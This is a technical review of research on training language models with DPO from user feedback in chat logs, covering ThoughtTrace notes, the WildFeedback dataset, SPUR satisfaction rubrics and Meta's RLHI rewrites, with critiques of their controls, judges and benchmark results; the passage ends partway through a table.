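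Training on 450 pairs from ThoughtTrace worked at least as well as training on 1,000 from WildChat, which is some evidence that the number of pairs isn't all that matters. However, the two sets come from different people, topics and assistants, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of pairs either.

Two further runs would separate the explanations. One would train on 450 randomly chosen thought-guided pairs. If the win rate stayed near 48, the number of pairs would matter little. The other would use only replies that had both a negative note and a message flagged as dissatisfied. GPT-5.4 would rewrite each reply once from the note and once from the message, producing two sets with the same prompts and rejected replies. Any remaining difference would come from the guidance. The thought-guided version should also omit the dissatisfaction label, since the message-guided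 rewriter had no equivalent.

Most developers also wouldn't be choosing between notes and messages from identical conversations, because they would have to pay participants to write notes but can collect chat logs for free. At the rate in this experiment, the million conversations in WildChat would yield over 200,000 message-guided pairs. Whether 1,000 thought-guided pairs are worth their cost depends on how they compare with 10,000 or 100,000 message-guided pairs, and Jin and colleagues tested only 1,000 pairs.

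### What GPT-5.4 contributes

All three trained models learned from replies rewritten by GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than Qwen3.5-4B. Each rewrite was also a second attempt, written with the first in view. Jin and colleagues did not test GPT-5.4 rewrites made without feedback, so they can't say how much, if any, of the 19 to 26 points comes from users.

DPO can produce gains this large without any user feedback. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on pairs of replies from two smaller models, always marking the three-billion-parameter model's reply as chosen and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's as rejected. No person or judge compared the replies, yet the trained model's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.2 to 36.1. The model that wrote the chosen replies scored only 17.8. Geng and colleagues attribute the gain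 to the difference in quality between the two replies, which gave the larger model a direction in which to improve.

Their training set was far bigger, with about 271,000 prompts, so the result doesn't prove that 1,000 pairs would do the same. But given that result, a large gain from DPO is weak evidence that user feedback caused the gain.

The gap in quality between rewrite and original could still be the main cause of the gains, even though the WildChat model gained least. That gap should be wider in WildChat, where the rejected replies come from older versions of ChatGPT, than in ThoughtTrace, where many come from leading models of 2026. But wider gaps don't always help more. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, the benefit levelled off once the average gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point quality scale. The gap between a GPT-5.4 rewrite and an old ChatGPT reply could well be past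 that point, and the same may be true of many ThoughtTrace pairs.

ThoughtTrace lacks a control in which GPT-5.4 is told to improve the same 1,000 disliked replies without seeing the note, the label or the next message. If training on these pairs also gave a win rate of about 48%, the notes would have helped only to select the replies. Revising 1,000 replies chosen at random would then test whether the selection mattered. The control used in the Meta study, a rewrite from scratch, would also hide the original reply from GPT-5.4.

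Jin and colleagues could get a rough answer from the data they already have. Of their 1,058 participants, 162 talked to GPT-5.4, so the same model wrote both replies in their pairs. Those rewrites still benefit from being second attempts, but not from a stronger model. There may be too few of these pairs to train on alone, but a judge could check whether the rewrites are clearly better than the originals.

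The choice of judge may add a smaller bias. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 both come from OpenAI, and a judge may favour a model that has learned to respond like one related to the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this by training copies of a model on answers from different language models and comparing how each judge scored them. Its bias score is roughly the percentage by which a judge overrates the copy trained on its own or a related model's answers, relative to the average of the two judges. The score averaged 23.6% when the same model wrote the training answers and judged the results. It fell to 8.9% when the writer and judge were different models in the same series, and to 2.8% when they belonged to different series from one company.

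The last case is probably closest to GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o. Li and colleagues found much less bias with DPO (5.2%) than with direct imitation of the answers (23.6%). However, the related model in their DPO test only chose between replies, whereas GPT-5.4 wrote them. Any such bias would favour all three trained models over the untrained one, so it would inflate the 19.0 points more than the 4.5. Judging the existing answers again with a model from another company would measure the bias without any new training.

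### A personal signal and a general test

Jin and colleagues present thought-guided rewrites as a signal for training personalised assistants, but their experiment trains a single model for all users. The experiment uses fewer preference pairs than there were participants, and the model's input doesn't identify who wrote the prompt, so the model can't learn which users like bullet points. At best, it learns what dissatisfied users tend to want.

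Arena-Hard can't measure personalisation either. Its challenging prompts come from other people, while 37% of the topics in ThoughtTrace concern culture and lifestyle, including travel and food, and under 7% concern technology. Improvement on such different requests suggests that the training taught something general, but it is weak evidence of whether the traveller would prefer the new reply.

Researchers could test this more directly by holding some participants out of the training data and generating new replies to their prompts with each trained model. The participants could then compare the replies themselves. It would be cheaper to have a judge check each new reply against the participant's note. Since each participant did two tasks, researchers could also test personalisation properly by giving a model the notes from one task and seeing whether its replies in the other improved.

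The experiment should also be repeated with larger models. Qwen3.5-4B started at a low win rate and had a lot to learn from GPT-5.4. If a model close to GPT-5.4 in ability improved by a similar amount, that would be stronger evidence that the gain came from the notes rather than from the better writing in the chosen replies.

### The hindsight problem

The rug example showed that a pair can teach a model to guess, because the rewriter has read the complaint while the model sees only the prompt. Jin and colleagues don't discuss this hindsight problem or test their own pairs for it, so we can only infer from how they build the pairs that the problem affects them.

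GPT-5.4 writes the chosen reply from the prompt $x$, the rejected reply $y_l$ and the user's feedback $f$, but the policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ has to produce a reply from $x$ alone. People who send the same $x$ would give different $f$, so training pushes the policy towards a blend of the rewrites their feedback would produce.

Such a pair could arise from the conversation with the gym-goer who had no microwave. The assistant had ended its recipe by asking whether to adapt it, for example for someone without a microwave. If GPT-5.4 misclassified the user's answer as a complaint, as it did in the guessing test, it would reject the original reply and write one that avoided microwaves from the start. Training on that pair would teach the model to prefer a reply that happened to guess the user's situation over one that asked about it.

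Thought-guided rewrites should have this problem less often, because in many notes participants judge the reply against what they had already asked for. For instance, a rewrite based on the private complaint about the padded workout plan would leave out the nutrition advice, which any assistant could have done from the prompt. In their next message, the same participant asked for a diet and mentioned that they were lactose intolerant and disliked eggs. A message-guided rewrite might add dairy-free, egg-free meals to the workout plan, which would give this participant more of what annoyed them and confuse other users who ask for a workout.

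Notes can still introduce new facts. In Jin and colleagues' example of a complaint about content, a user wants specific hotels within their budget. If the user hasn't stated the budget, GPT-5.4 must either invent one or ask, and it is instructed to address the complaint directly, which favours answering over asking.

The particular guesses may do little harm, since details such as one user having no microwave and another having no oven should largely cancel out over 1,000 pairs. But the habit of guessing may not cancel out. Several of the original replies that Jin and colleagues print end with a question or an offer to adjust the answer. If GPT-5.4 tends to leave these out because its input already shows what the user wanted, questions will be more common in the rejected replies than in the chosen ones.

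DPO can greatly exaggerate a small but consistent difference like this. In one experiment, Geng and colleagues trained a model on pairs in which the chosen reply had three bold section headings and the rejected reply had two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings per reply to 81.1. When both replies had three headings, the average barely changed. In the same way, if the chosen replies contain slightly fewer questions than the rejected ones, DPO could produce a model that almost never asks one.

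Some users would prefer fewer questions. The user with anxiety eventually asked the assistant why it kept asking questions instead of offering solutions. A good assistant has to judge when a missing fact matters enough to ask about, and it learns little about that from preference pairs written with hindsight.

Arena-Hard is unlikely to reveal the problem because its judge compares finished answers without being subject to a real user's constraints, such as their kitchen equipment, budget or allergies. A confident guess can therefore look better than a sensible question.

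The reasons that participants wrote could make the problem worse if GPT-5.4 used them in the same way as the reactions. Jin and colleagues collected about 4,700 reasons but trained only on reactions, and they propose using both next. If the traveller's reason showed that they were inexperienced, GPT-5.4 could explain every step for a beginner. The model in training would get the same brief question without the reason, and might learn to give beginner explanations to experienced travellers. If the prompt included the reason during training, the model could learn when such an explanation is useful, but it would then need similar information about its users after deployment.

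Researchers could count the questions in the chosen and rejected replies, and in the models' answers before and after training, to see whether questions became less common. They could also mark the rewrites that depend on facts missing from the prompt, then train one model on the pairs containing them and another on an equal number of other pairs. Both models would then answer deliberately incomplete requests from simulated users with hidden constraints. If the model trained on the marked pairs asked fewer questions and made more wrong assumptions, this would confirm the hindsight problem. Researchers could then drop those pairs or have GPT-5.4 rewrite the chosen replies to ask for the missing fact.

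## WildFeedback: preference pairs from complaints in chat logs

Most developers have chat logs but no private notes, so they have to find disliked replies from the messages alone. WildFeedback, which Shi and colleagues at Microsoft and four American universities first posted in August 2024, was an early attempt to automate the whole process, from detecting a complaint to testing the trained model. Later work builds on it. For example, Wang and colleagues trained their DRIFT models on its data. The paper was formally published in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, but its models are now old. "GPT-4" in the paper mostly means GPT-4o from May 2024, and the models it trained were small open-weight ones such as Phi 3 and LLaMA 3, so current models may not gain as much from the method.

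### Learning the signs from thumb ratings

A detector needs a list of things that dissatisfied users do. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, derive such a list from conversations that users rated with a thumb up or down. They call the method SPUR, short for Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics. It has three steps:

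1. GPT-4 reads a rated conversation and gives up to three reasons, based only on the text, why the user was satisfied or dissatisfied.
2. GPT-4 condenses the reasons into two rubrics of ten items each, one for satisfaction (SAT) and one for dissatisfaction (DSAT). The reasons don't fit into a single prompt, so it works through them in batches of 100 and carries the latest rubric forward into the next batch.
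3. GPT-4 checks an unrated conversation against all 20 items. An item that doesn't apply scores 0. One that does apply scores from 1 to 10, depending on how much it is likely to affect the user's satisfaction. The final score is the SAT total minus the DSAT total.

Lin and colleagues tested SPUR on Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chat assistant, using about 400 rated conversations to learn the rubrics. SPUR scored 75.4 on F1, a measure out of 100 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. GPT-4 without a rubric scored 68.3, and a simple linear model on embeddings scored 73.3, so SPUR's advantage was modest. A reward model of the kind used in reinforcement learning from human feedback scored only 52.7. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which came from outside judges rather than the person in the conversation.

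*LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) reports a better estimator, with higher scores than SPUR's on conversations with task-oriented assistants. SPUR is still a common baseline, and Wang and colleagues included a version of it in their 2026 benchmark of Chinese planning conversations.

Lin and colleagues also ran two small classifiers on a week of Copilot traffic, one for thanks and one for negative feedback. The text contained more complaints and less praise than the thumb ratings. A company that relies only on thumb ratings will therefore overestimate user satisfaction, which is a good argument for mining the text.

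### From rubrics to labels

Shi and colleagues adapted the SPUR rubrics into nine items for each label. The SAT items are gratitude, praise, learning something, following the assistant's suggestions, sharing personal details, friendly humour, acknowledgment, a positive ending, and "getting there", meaning the replies are improving but aren't yet right. The table lists the DSAT items and each one's share of the complaints that human annotators found in a sample.

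| DSAT item | What the user does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | Asks for a changed reply, or keeps asking similar questions | 50.4% |
| Factual error | Points out a mistake or contradiction | 18.6% |
| Negative feedback | Expresses frustration, annoyance or anger | 9.6% |
| Style | Wants another format, tone or length | 7.0% |
| Insufficient detail | Wants something more specific or useful | 5.5% |
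| Unrealistic expectation | Won't accept what the assistant can't do | 4.8% |
| Ignored | Implies that the reply missed the request | 3.9% |
| No engagement | Doesn't respond to the assistant's questions | 0.2% |
| Lower quality | Finds the service worse than before or elsewhere | 0% |

Of these complaints, 7% are about style, whereas about half of the dissatisfied notes in ThoughtTrace were about presentation or scope. This fits the idea that users put up with such faults without mentioning them. But the comparison is rough, because a request for revision may also be about length or tone.

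SPUR's accuracy doesn't carry over to WildFeedback, although Shi and colleagues describe their changes to the rubrics as minor. SPUR scores whole conversations, but building a preference pair requires knowing which reply the user disliked, so Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 label every user message. The rubrics also came from a different assistant, and Lin and colleagues had found that rubrics work less well on systems other than the one they were learned from. On three sets of conversations with task-oriented systems, rubrics learned from the same system scored on average 13% better than those from Copilot.

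GPT-4 was instructed to base its labels solely on the user's message, so the label "factual error" means that the user alleged a mistake, whether or not there was one. When the user is wrong, a rewrite that follows the complaint could be less accurate than the original response.

GPT-4 labelled all 148,715 multi-turn conversations in WildChat and found dissatisfaction in 13,582 (9.1%) and satisfaction in 5,447 (3.7%). The conversations with dissatisfaction contained 27,711 complaints, about two each, and the final dataset has 20,281 preference pairs. Shi and colleagues warn that people who complain may be a minority of users, and that training on their complaints could give their preferences too much weight.

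### What a kappa of 0.50 means

To check the labels, four expert annotators classified over 500 messages from 50 conversations, with at least two annotators for each conversation. They settled their disagreements by discussion, and Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with the result. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two labellers would reach by luck:

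$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of messages on which the labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

GPT-4 matched the annotators' dissatisfaction labels on 81.8% of messages. But most messages contain no complaint, so labelling at random at the same rates would produce about 63% agreement. This gives a kappa of $(0.818 - 0.633)/(1 - 0.633) \approx 0.50$. The kappa for satisfaction was 0.69. The annotators' kappas with each other, before they discussed their labels, were only slightly higher, at 0.54 for dissatisfaction and 0.70 for satisfaction. Much of the disagreement between GPT-4 and the annotators therefore comes from the difficulty of the task, because careful readers often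 can't agree on whether a message is a complaint.

Shi and colleagues also report that 83.3% of the messages GPT-4 flagged as dissatisfied were correct, and that it found 48.4% of the real complaints. Together these figures imply the following counts for every 1,000 messages in the sample:

| | GPT-4 flags it | GPT-4 doesn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators see a complaint | 144 | 153 |
| Annotators see none | 29 | 674 |

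The developer loses some training data by missing 153 complaints, and the missed ones probably aren't a random selection, because angry messages are easier to detect than polite ones. The question about kitchen ingredients in the rug example could easily be missed, since it contains no criticism and doesn't ask for a new version.

The 29 false alarms do more harm, because each can produce a pair that trains the model away from a reply the user was content with. At this rate, about one pair in six would be wrong, or some 3,400 of the 20,281. The real number may be higher, because false alarms usually make up a larger share of flagged messages when complaints are rarer. GPT-4 flagged about 17% of the messages in the sample but under 9% of user messages in WildChat as a whole. The annotators also saw only the text. ThoughtTrace showed that a user's private opinion can be the opposite of what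 the next message suggests, so the error rate could be higher still if measured against users' own opinions.

### Two ways of writing the pairs

For each conversation with feedback, GPT-4 listed the user's preferences in full sentences, for example that the user prefers concise and direct answers. A model then wrote the chosen reply with this list as its system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation. GPT-4 wrote the chosen replies in the GPT-4 version of the data, while the model in training wrote both the chosen and rejected replies in the on-policy version.

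In the on-policy version, GPT-4 writes none of the replies, which removes the stronger teacher that complicates the ThoughtTrace results. GPT-4 still detects and summarises the complaints, and filters out pairs whose chosen replies don't meet the users' preferences.

The hindsight problem applies to both versions because the trained model never receives the list of preferences. Half of the complaints are requests for revision, so many of the preferences may be new wishes that nobody could have guessed from the first message.

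Some preferences are also harmful. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who wants "unfiltered" answers. Whenever a model wrote a chosen reply, they instructed it to keep the reply safe, and OpenAI's moderation tool removed some conversations automatically. They acknowledge that these measures aren't foolproof. The rejected replies were written without the safety instruction, so if it made the chosen replies more cautious, DPO would teach the model being trained to be more cautious in general, which no user had asked for.

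### Why the judge needed a checklist

An LLM judge that sees only a request and two replies must use its own criteria to compare them. When Shi and colleagues showed GPT-4 a sample of their pairs this way, it often preferred the rejected reply. It preferred the chosen reply more often when they also gave it the user's preferences.

Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's preferences differ from those of users. The chosen replies may also have lost something in meeting this user's preference, such as detail that other users would want. In that case the judge's assessment was reasonable, because the trained model will answer those users too.

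WildFeedback therefore uses a checklist-guided evaluation adapted from WildBench. GPT-4 reads the conversation, two replies, and a checklist of the user's preferences, then chooses one of five verdicts, ranging from the first reply being much better to the second being much better. It may also consider qualities that aren't on the checklist.

Six experts tested this judge on 200 conversations. GPT-4's verdict matched the experts' final verdict in 57% of cases (kappa 0.37), while the experts had agreed with one another in 63% (kappa 0.44). A single verdict is therefore unreliable, but an average over hundreds of comparisons is more useful, provided the judge's errors don't systematically favour one model.

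### Gains over UltraFeedback

Shi and colleagues trained each model for one epoch of supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate the chosen replies, and then for one epoch of DPO on the pairs. A learning rate borrowed from an earlier recipe made the models stop producing sensible text after a few dozen steps.

The first version of the paper compared the trained models only with untrained ones. A later version added a much better comparison, with models trained on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset whose prompts come from collections of instructions. Shi and colleagues generated new replies to these prompts without using any user complaints. For the GPT-4 version, GPT-4 wrote two replies to each of 20,000 prompts and picked the better one. For the on-policy version, the model in training wrote five replies, GPT-4 picked the best, and one of the other four became the rejected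 reply.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and ordinary win rates on Arena-Hard, in per cent.

| Training data | AlpacaEval: Phi 3 | LLaMA 3 | Qwen 2 | Arena-Hard: Phi 3 | LLaMA 3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 15.4 | 20.6 | 24.9 |
| UltraFeedback, on-policy | 27.2 | 28.8 | 38.3 | 28.7 | 20.2 | 29.2 |
| WildFeedback, on-policy | 29.0 | 30.1 | 42.6 | 30.1 | 22.1 | 36.1 |
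| UltraFeedback, GPT-4 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 40.6 | 30.5 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| WildFeedback, GPT-4 | 34.9 | 34.2 | 39.4 | 32.4 | 32.9 | 27.9 |

Averaged over the three models and both versions, WildFeedback raised scores by about 10 points on each benchmark and UltraFeedback by about 8, so roughly four fifths of the improvement is available without any complaints from users.

Shi and colleagues write that WildFeedback consistently outperforms UltraFeedback. It scores higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons in the table, but most of its leads are under 2.5 points, and any one of those could be due to chance. Its clearest leads are for Qwen 2 trained on its own replies, at 4.3 points on AlpacaEval and 6.9 on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval's raw win rate, each dataset wins three of six comparisons.

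The second test used 540 tasks from WildChat. None of the conversations or users appeared in the training data. Shi and colleagues grouped the prompts and preferences into 70 clusters and took the most typical examples from each, to measure what most users want rather than one person's quirks. The figures below are averages over the three models and both versions of the data.

| WildFeedback model against | Checklist | Wins | Ties | Losses |
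|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Yes | 55.6% | 14.2% | 30.2% |
| Untrained model | No | 53.1% | 14.8% | 32.1% |
| UltraFeedback model | Yes | 51.5% | 13.4% | 35.1% |
| UltraFeedback model | No | 47.2% | 14.7% | 38.1% |

With the checklist, the lead over UltraFeedback grows from about 9 points to 16. This is the best evidence in the paper that the models learned something specific from the complaints, since a general improvement in quality would help about equally with or without it.

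But the checklist comes from the same process as the training data. GPT-4 summarised complaints into preferences, which shaped the chosen replies, and then scored the trained models against more preferences of the same kind. If its summaries misread users in a consistent way, for example by treating every request for a change as a wish for brevity, the models would learn the misreading and score higher for it. The users who complained never saw the new replies, so their reactions could not reveal such an error.

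WildFeedback and UltraFeedback differ in more than the complaints. WildFeedback's prompts and the test tasks both come from real conversations, which gives models trained on WildFeedback an advantage on the held-out set. In the GPT-4 version of WildFeedback, the rejected replies are older ChatGPT answers, whereas GPT-4 wrote both replies in the UltraFeedback pairs, so the gap in quality is probably wider in WildFeedback. To isolate the effect of the complaints, Shi and colleagues could have run the UltraFeedback procedure on the WildChat prompts, with GPT-4 writing or choosing replies without seeing what the user wanted. If models trained on those pairs had done as well as the WildFeedback models, the advantage would have come from the prompts.

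## User-guided rewrites in Meta's RLHI study

A year after WildFeedback, Jin and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University ran something close to the control experiment it lacked. They had a model answer WildChat prompts a second time, either with or without the user's follow-up in view, and compared the effects of training on each set of answers. Their approach, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), has two methods, both of which train with DPO. User-guided rewrites apply to replies that drew a follow-up, and user-based rewards apply to requests that didn't. Jin later led ThoughtTrace, whose message-guided pipeline closely resembles user-guided rewrites.

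### Which follow-ups count as feedback

The first message in each conversation is the initial request. GPT-4o sorted the rest of the user messages in WildChat-1M into four types.

| Type | Share of user messages | Example from WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Initial request | 27.07% | Asks for 20 summer camp themes |
| New request | 40.40% | Asks for English lessons after asking how to talk to a girl |
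| Re-attempt with feedback | 26.51% | "give me 20 more make them creative" |
| Re-attempt without feedback | 4.77% | "give me 20 more" |
| Positive feedback | 1.25% | "Thank you" |

Once initial requests are excluded, re-attempts with feedback make up about 36% of follow-ups. RLHI treats the reply before each of them as unsatisfactory, which is too broad an assumption. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in a fictional world, gets an answer, and then asks how different social classes there interpret it. Nothing suggests that the first answer was bad. GPT-4o could not check this because it was given only the user's two messages, without the reply between them.

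A stricter definition gives a much lower figure. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used another model to classify 10,000 WildChat follow-ups, showing it the assistant's reply as well. The model found negative feedback in 17%, positive in 1%, and neither in 82%. If that rate is right, fewer than half of RLHI's re-attempts with feedback are complaints. Jin and colleagues counted only 2.9% of user messages in ThoughtTrace as re-attempts, and would probably have classed the hood question as an extension of the task. Newer models may also need less correcting, and the RLHI paper predicts that the shares will change as models improve.

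After the fifth turn, 83.15% of user messages are re-attempts with feedback. People who stay that long are mostly still working on the same task, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that they are increasingly unhappy.

### From follow-up to pair

Jin and colleagues kept English-speaking users with 3 to 100 conversations, dropped conversations of more than ten turns, and had a language model pick out the users who gave meaningful feedback. To avoid training on GPT outputs, they then replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the small open-weight model they planned to train.

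Llama then revised its own reply using the user's follow-up. Its instructions were to keep the revision about as long as the original unless the user wanted more, to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggested otherwise, and not to mention the feedback. The revision became the chosen reply, and the original became the rejected one.

Since Llama wrote both replies, the gains can't come from a stronger model's writing, as they might in ThoughtTrace. But the users wrote their follow-ups about the original replies, which Llama's replaced. One user asked for a 2,000-word essay, got about 9,400 characters from ChatGPT (perhaps 1,500 words), and wrote back "i said 2000 + word". If Llama's essay was already long enough, the pair rejects a reply the user never saw for a fault it didn't have. Complaints about vagueness probably apply to Llama's replies too, since most models are vague in similar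 ways, but a complaint about a particular mistake usually won't. Jin and colleagues don't report how often the follow-ups applied to Llama's replies.

A reward model called Athene-RM-8B then scored both replies. A pair had to pass four tests:

- The rewrite scores no lower than the original.
- The rejected reply has a length of at least 1,878 (presumably in characters).
- The rejected reply has a reward of at least −1.
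- The gap between the two rewards is at most 1.

The last three tests come from *R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that unclear prompts produce short, poor answers that vary widely. It therefore treats a short or low-scoring rejected reply, or a wide gap in scores, as a sign of a bad prompt. In data built from complaints, though, these tests discard some of the replies that users had most reason to dislike, and the pairs in which the follow-up helped most.

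### Adding a persona to the loss

RLHI also gives the model some information about who is asking. From each user's messages, a language model writes a persona, a list of up to five points about how that person likes the assistant to respond. The persona goes into the prompt during training, so the DPO loss becomes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{persona}} = -\mathbb{E}_{u,i}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, p_u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x, p_u)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, p_u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x, p_u)}\right)\right]$$

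Here $p_u$ is the persona of user $u$, $i$ numbers that user's training examples, and $x$ is the conversation up to the disliked reply. The other symbols mean the same as in the standard loss. The only change from that loss is that every probability depends on the persona as well as the conversation. The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which is needed if training minimises the loss.

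This partly solves the hindsight problem. If the woman with the stained rug often asks for household remedies, her persona can include this, and the model can learn to suggest vinegar to people like her without suggesting it to everyone. But the model can't use a persona to predict a wish that comes up only once, like the question about hoods and social class.

Jin and colleagues don't say whether they excluded the conversation that produced each preference pair from the persona used with it. If they included it, some personas already contained the user's complaint, which would make training easier than real use. For users with only three conversations, one complaint could shape much of the persona.

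### Requests without a follow-up

User-based rewards require only the user's prompt and persona, not a reaction. Llama generates 64 replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them using the persona, and the highest and lowest scorers become the chosen and rejected replies. Training is online, so the model keeps generating new candidates as it changes. As a control, Jin and colleagues ran the same procedure without giving the reward model the persona.

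### Feedback against a second attempt

For user-guided rewrites, the control is the rewrite from scratch, for which Llama sees neither its first reply nor the follow-up.

Jin and colleagues built a test, WildChat UserEval, from 100 users with at least ten conversations each. They held out each user's last five conversations and had the trained model answer every user message in them. OpenAI's o3 then predicted whether the user would prefer the model's answer or ChatGPT's original one, considering instruction-following, quality and fit with the user's persona. In a second version of the test, the model also received a persona it had generated from the user's earlier conversations.

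The table gives win rates in per cent. On AlpacaEval 2, "LC" is the length-controlled rate.

| Training | UserEval | UserEval, with persona | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, LC | AlpacaEval, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 31.3 | 21.3 | 20.9 | 21.8 |
| Rewrites from scratch | 46.3 | 47.3 | 50.0 | 34.7 | 31.0 |
| User-guided rewrites | 52.0 | 54.9 | 51.2 | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| Rewards without persona | 47.9 | 48.4 | 64.4 | 77.0 | 73.3 |
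| User-based rewards | 51.3 | 52.5 | 64.3 | 77.9 | 83.4 |

On UserEval, training on user-guided rewrites gains 19.5 points over the untrained model. Training on rewrites from scratch gains 13.8, so the users' follow-ups account for at most 5.7 points, or about 30% of the gain. On Arena-Hard they account for 1.2 points out of 29.9. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but UserEval covers well over 1,000 replies, so the 5.7-point gap is probably real, while 1.2 points on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts could easily be chance. User feedback seems to help with what users ask for and to make little difference on a general benchmark. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using feedback doesn't always beat regeneration.

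The lead is larger on opening messages (57.0 against 47.2) than on later ones (49.9 against 45.9). This is encouraging because a model that has learned to prevent complaints should improve most before the user has made any.

Length may explain part of the lead. On AlpacaEval, the user-guided model beats the from-scratch model by 7.5 points on the raw win rate but by only 0.5 after correction for length, which suggests that it writes longer replies. UserEval doesn't correct for length. Users often follow up to ask for more, so a model trained on their follow-ups could well learn to write more. That isn't necessarily a fault. When Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users, 49.9% favoured expansive answers and 36.0% concise ones. But if the model mostly learned to write longer replies, a developer could get the same result by adding a line to the system prompt asking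 for them.

The control also removes both the user's follow-up and the first draft. Some of the 5.7 points may therefore come from revising a draft, which often improves it whatever the user wrote. A third version, in which Llama revised its reply without feedback, would have shown how many.

### Personalisation and the judge's persona

In one of its separate verdicts, o3 judged only how well a reply fitted the user's persona. The untrained model won 38.2% of these comparisons, the from-scratch model 52.5% and the user-guided model 54.6%. So most of the improvement in "personalisation" came without any feedback from the user. WildChat users have fairly uniform tastes (84.5% prefer a serious tone and 77.1% a structured answer), so a model can satisfy most of them by writing the same kind of reply for everyone.

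When the models also received a persona, the user-guided model rose to 62.5%, compared with 54.6% for the from-scratch model and 39.8% for the untrained one. This is the best sign that user-guided training taught the model to use a persona rather than just to write in a popular style.

However, o3 wrote the personas it used for scoring with the same prompt that Jin and colleagues used to write the training personas. As with WildFeedback's checklist, the models could therefore score higher by learning errors the prompt introduced about users. The held-out conversations offered a better test. They include what users wrote next, so a judge could have checked whether each new reply would have made the user's complaint unnecessary.

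Ten people also judged 50 randomly chosen turns each without knowing which model had written which reply. The user-guided model won 72.6% of comparisons with the untrained Llama, and the model trained with user-based rewards won 74.0%. Both margins are too wide to be due to chance. But the judges were not the original users, and they didn't compare user-guided rewrites with rewrites from scratch, so their votes confirm only that the whole procedure improved the model.

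### How much the reward model does

Most of the gain from user-guided rewrites depended on the quality filter. Without it, the rewrites improved on the untrained model by just 2.5 points on UserEval and 3.3 on the average of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. With it, Jin and colleagues report gains of 23.4 and 17.7 points. The scores in their results tables imply about 22.4 and 22.1, a discrepancy they don't explain. They attribute the difference between filtered and unfiltered results to noise in real conversations, including poor prompts and feedback that is harmful or contradicts what the user asked for earlier.

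The filter checks that the rewrite beats the original and applies three tests of prompt quality, but the experiment removes all four at once. Results from Yu and colleagues suggest that the first check accounts for much of the filter's benefit. They trained the same Llama model on WildChat prompts with no user feedback, using a reward model or a larger language model to choose the best and worst of 64 replies. The trained model scored 57.8 on AlpacaEval (length-controlled) and 43.1 on Arena-Hard. Filtering the prompts contributed only about 9 points on each benchmark, and most of the remaining gain came from training on pairs picked by an automatic scorer.

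User-based rewards fit this pattern. Adding the persona made almost no difference on Arena-Hard or on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, where the reward model alone produced nearly all of the gain, but it raised the UserEval score by 3.4 points.

The reward model is therefore the main source of outside guidance in RLHI, even though Llama writes all the replies. Peng and colleagues report that this model, Athene-RM-8B, picks the better reply 89.8% of the time on the easy part of RM-Bench, a test for reward models. On the hard part, where style and length favour the worse reply, its accuracy falls to 51.4%, about chance. If a user complains that an answer is polished but wrong, the filter may therefore discard a plainer, correct rewrite. Peng and colleagues' own reward model, trained directly on WildChat follow-ups, scored 69.7% on the hard part, so using it as the filter would be an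 obvious next experiment.

Removing the filter altogether would be risky, at least for safety. Peng and colleagues found that some users complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request. Their pipeline corrected 572 such cases in a dataset of about 186,000. Without this correction, the smaller of their two reward models chose the proper refusal in 28.5% of test cases instead of 90.4%. RLHI's rewriting instructions should catch many such complaints, but Jin and colleagues report no safety benchmark results.

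The dependence on filtering may also come partly from the use of preference pairs. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used neither pairs nor a reward model and still made small gains on some benchmarks with unfiltered WildChat conversations. The RLHI study lacks a comparison between user-guided rewrites and rewrites from scratch with the filter switched off for both, which would show whether the follow-ups are useful before the reward model has chosen among them.

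### Many users or a few

The training data came from 1,268 users, most of whom supplied only a few examples. Jin and colleagues also built datasets of equal size from ten users with long histories. Models trained on data from the larger group won more often on UserEval and improved faster as the data grew. Peng and colleagues' reward models also did better at every data size when the feedback came from ten times as many people.

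The advantage of training on many users could come from more varied topics or from more varied tastes, since ten heavy users ask about fewer subjects than a thousand occasional ones. Either way, a developer with a fixed training budget should use a little data from each of many people. The result also fits the idea that RLHI mostly teaches a model what users have in common, because extensive data from a few individuals helped less.

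### Simulated users and mathematics

No public dataset contains examples of real users correcting a model's reasoning, so Jin and colleagues simulated the users. They took 10,000 wrong solutions from PRM800K, a dataset of model-written answers to maths problems in which people have marked each step as right or wrong. The simulated user pointed out the first bad step without correcting it, in a message such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". The model then revised the solution, and training proceeded as before but without personas.

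| Benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva (maths) | 20.2 | 25.4 |
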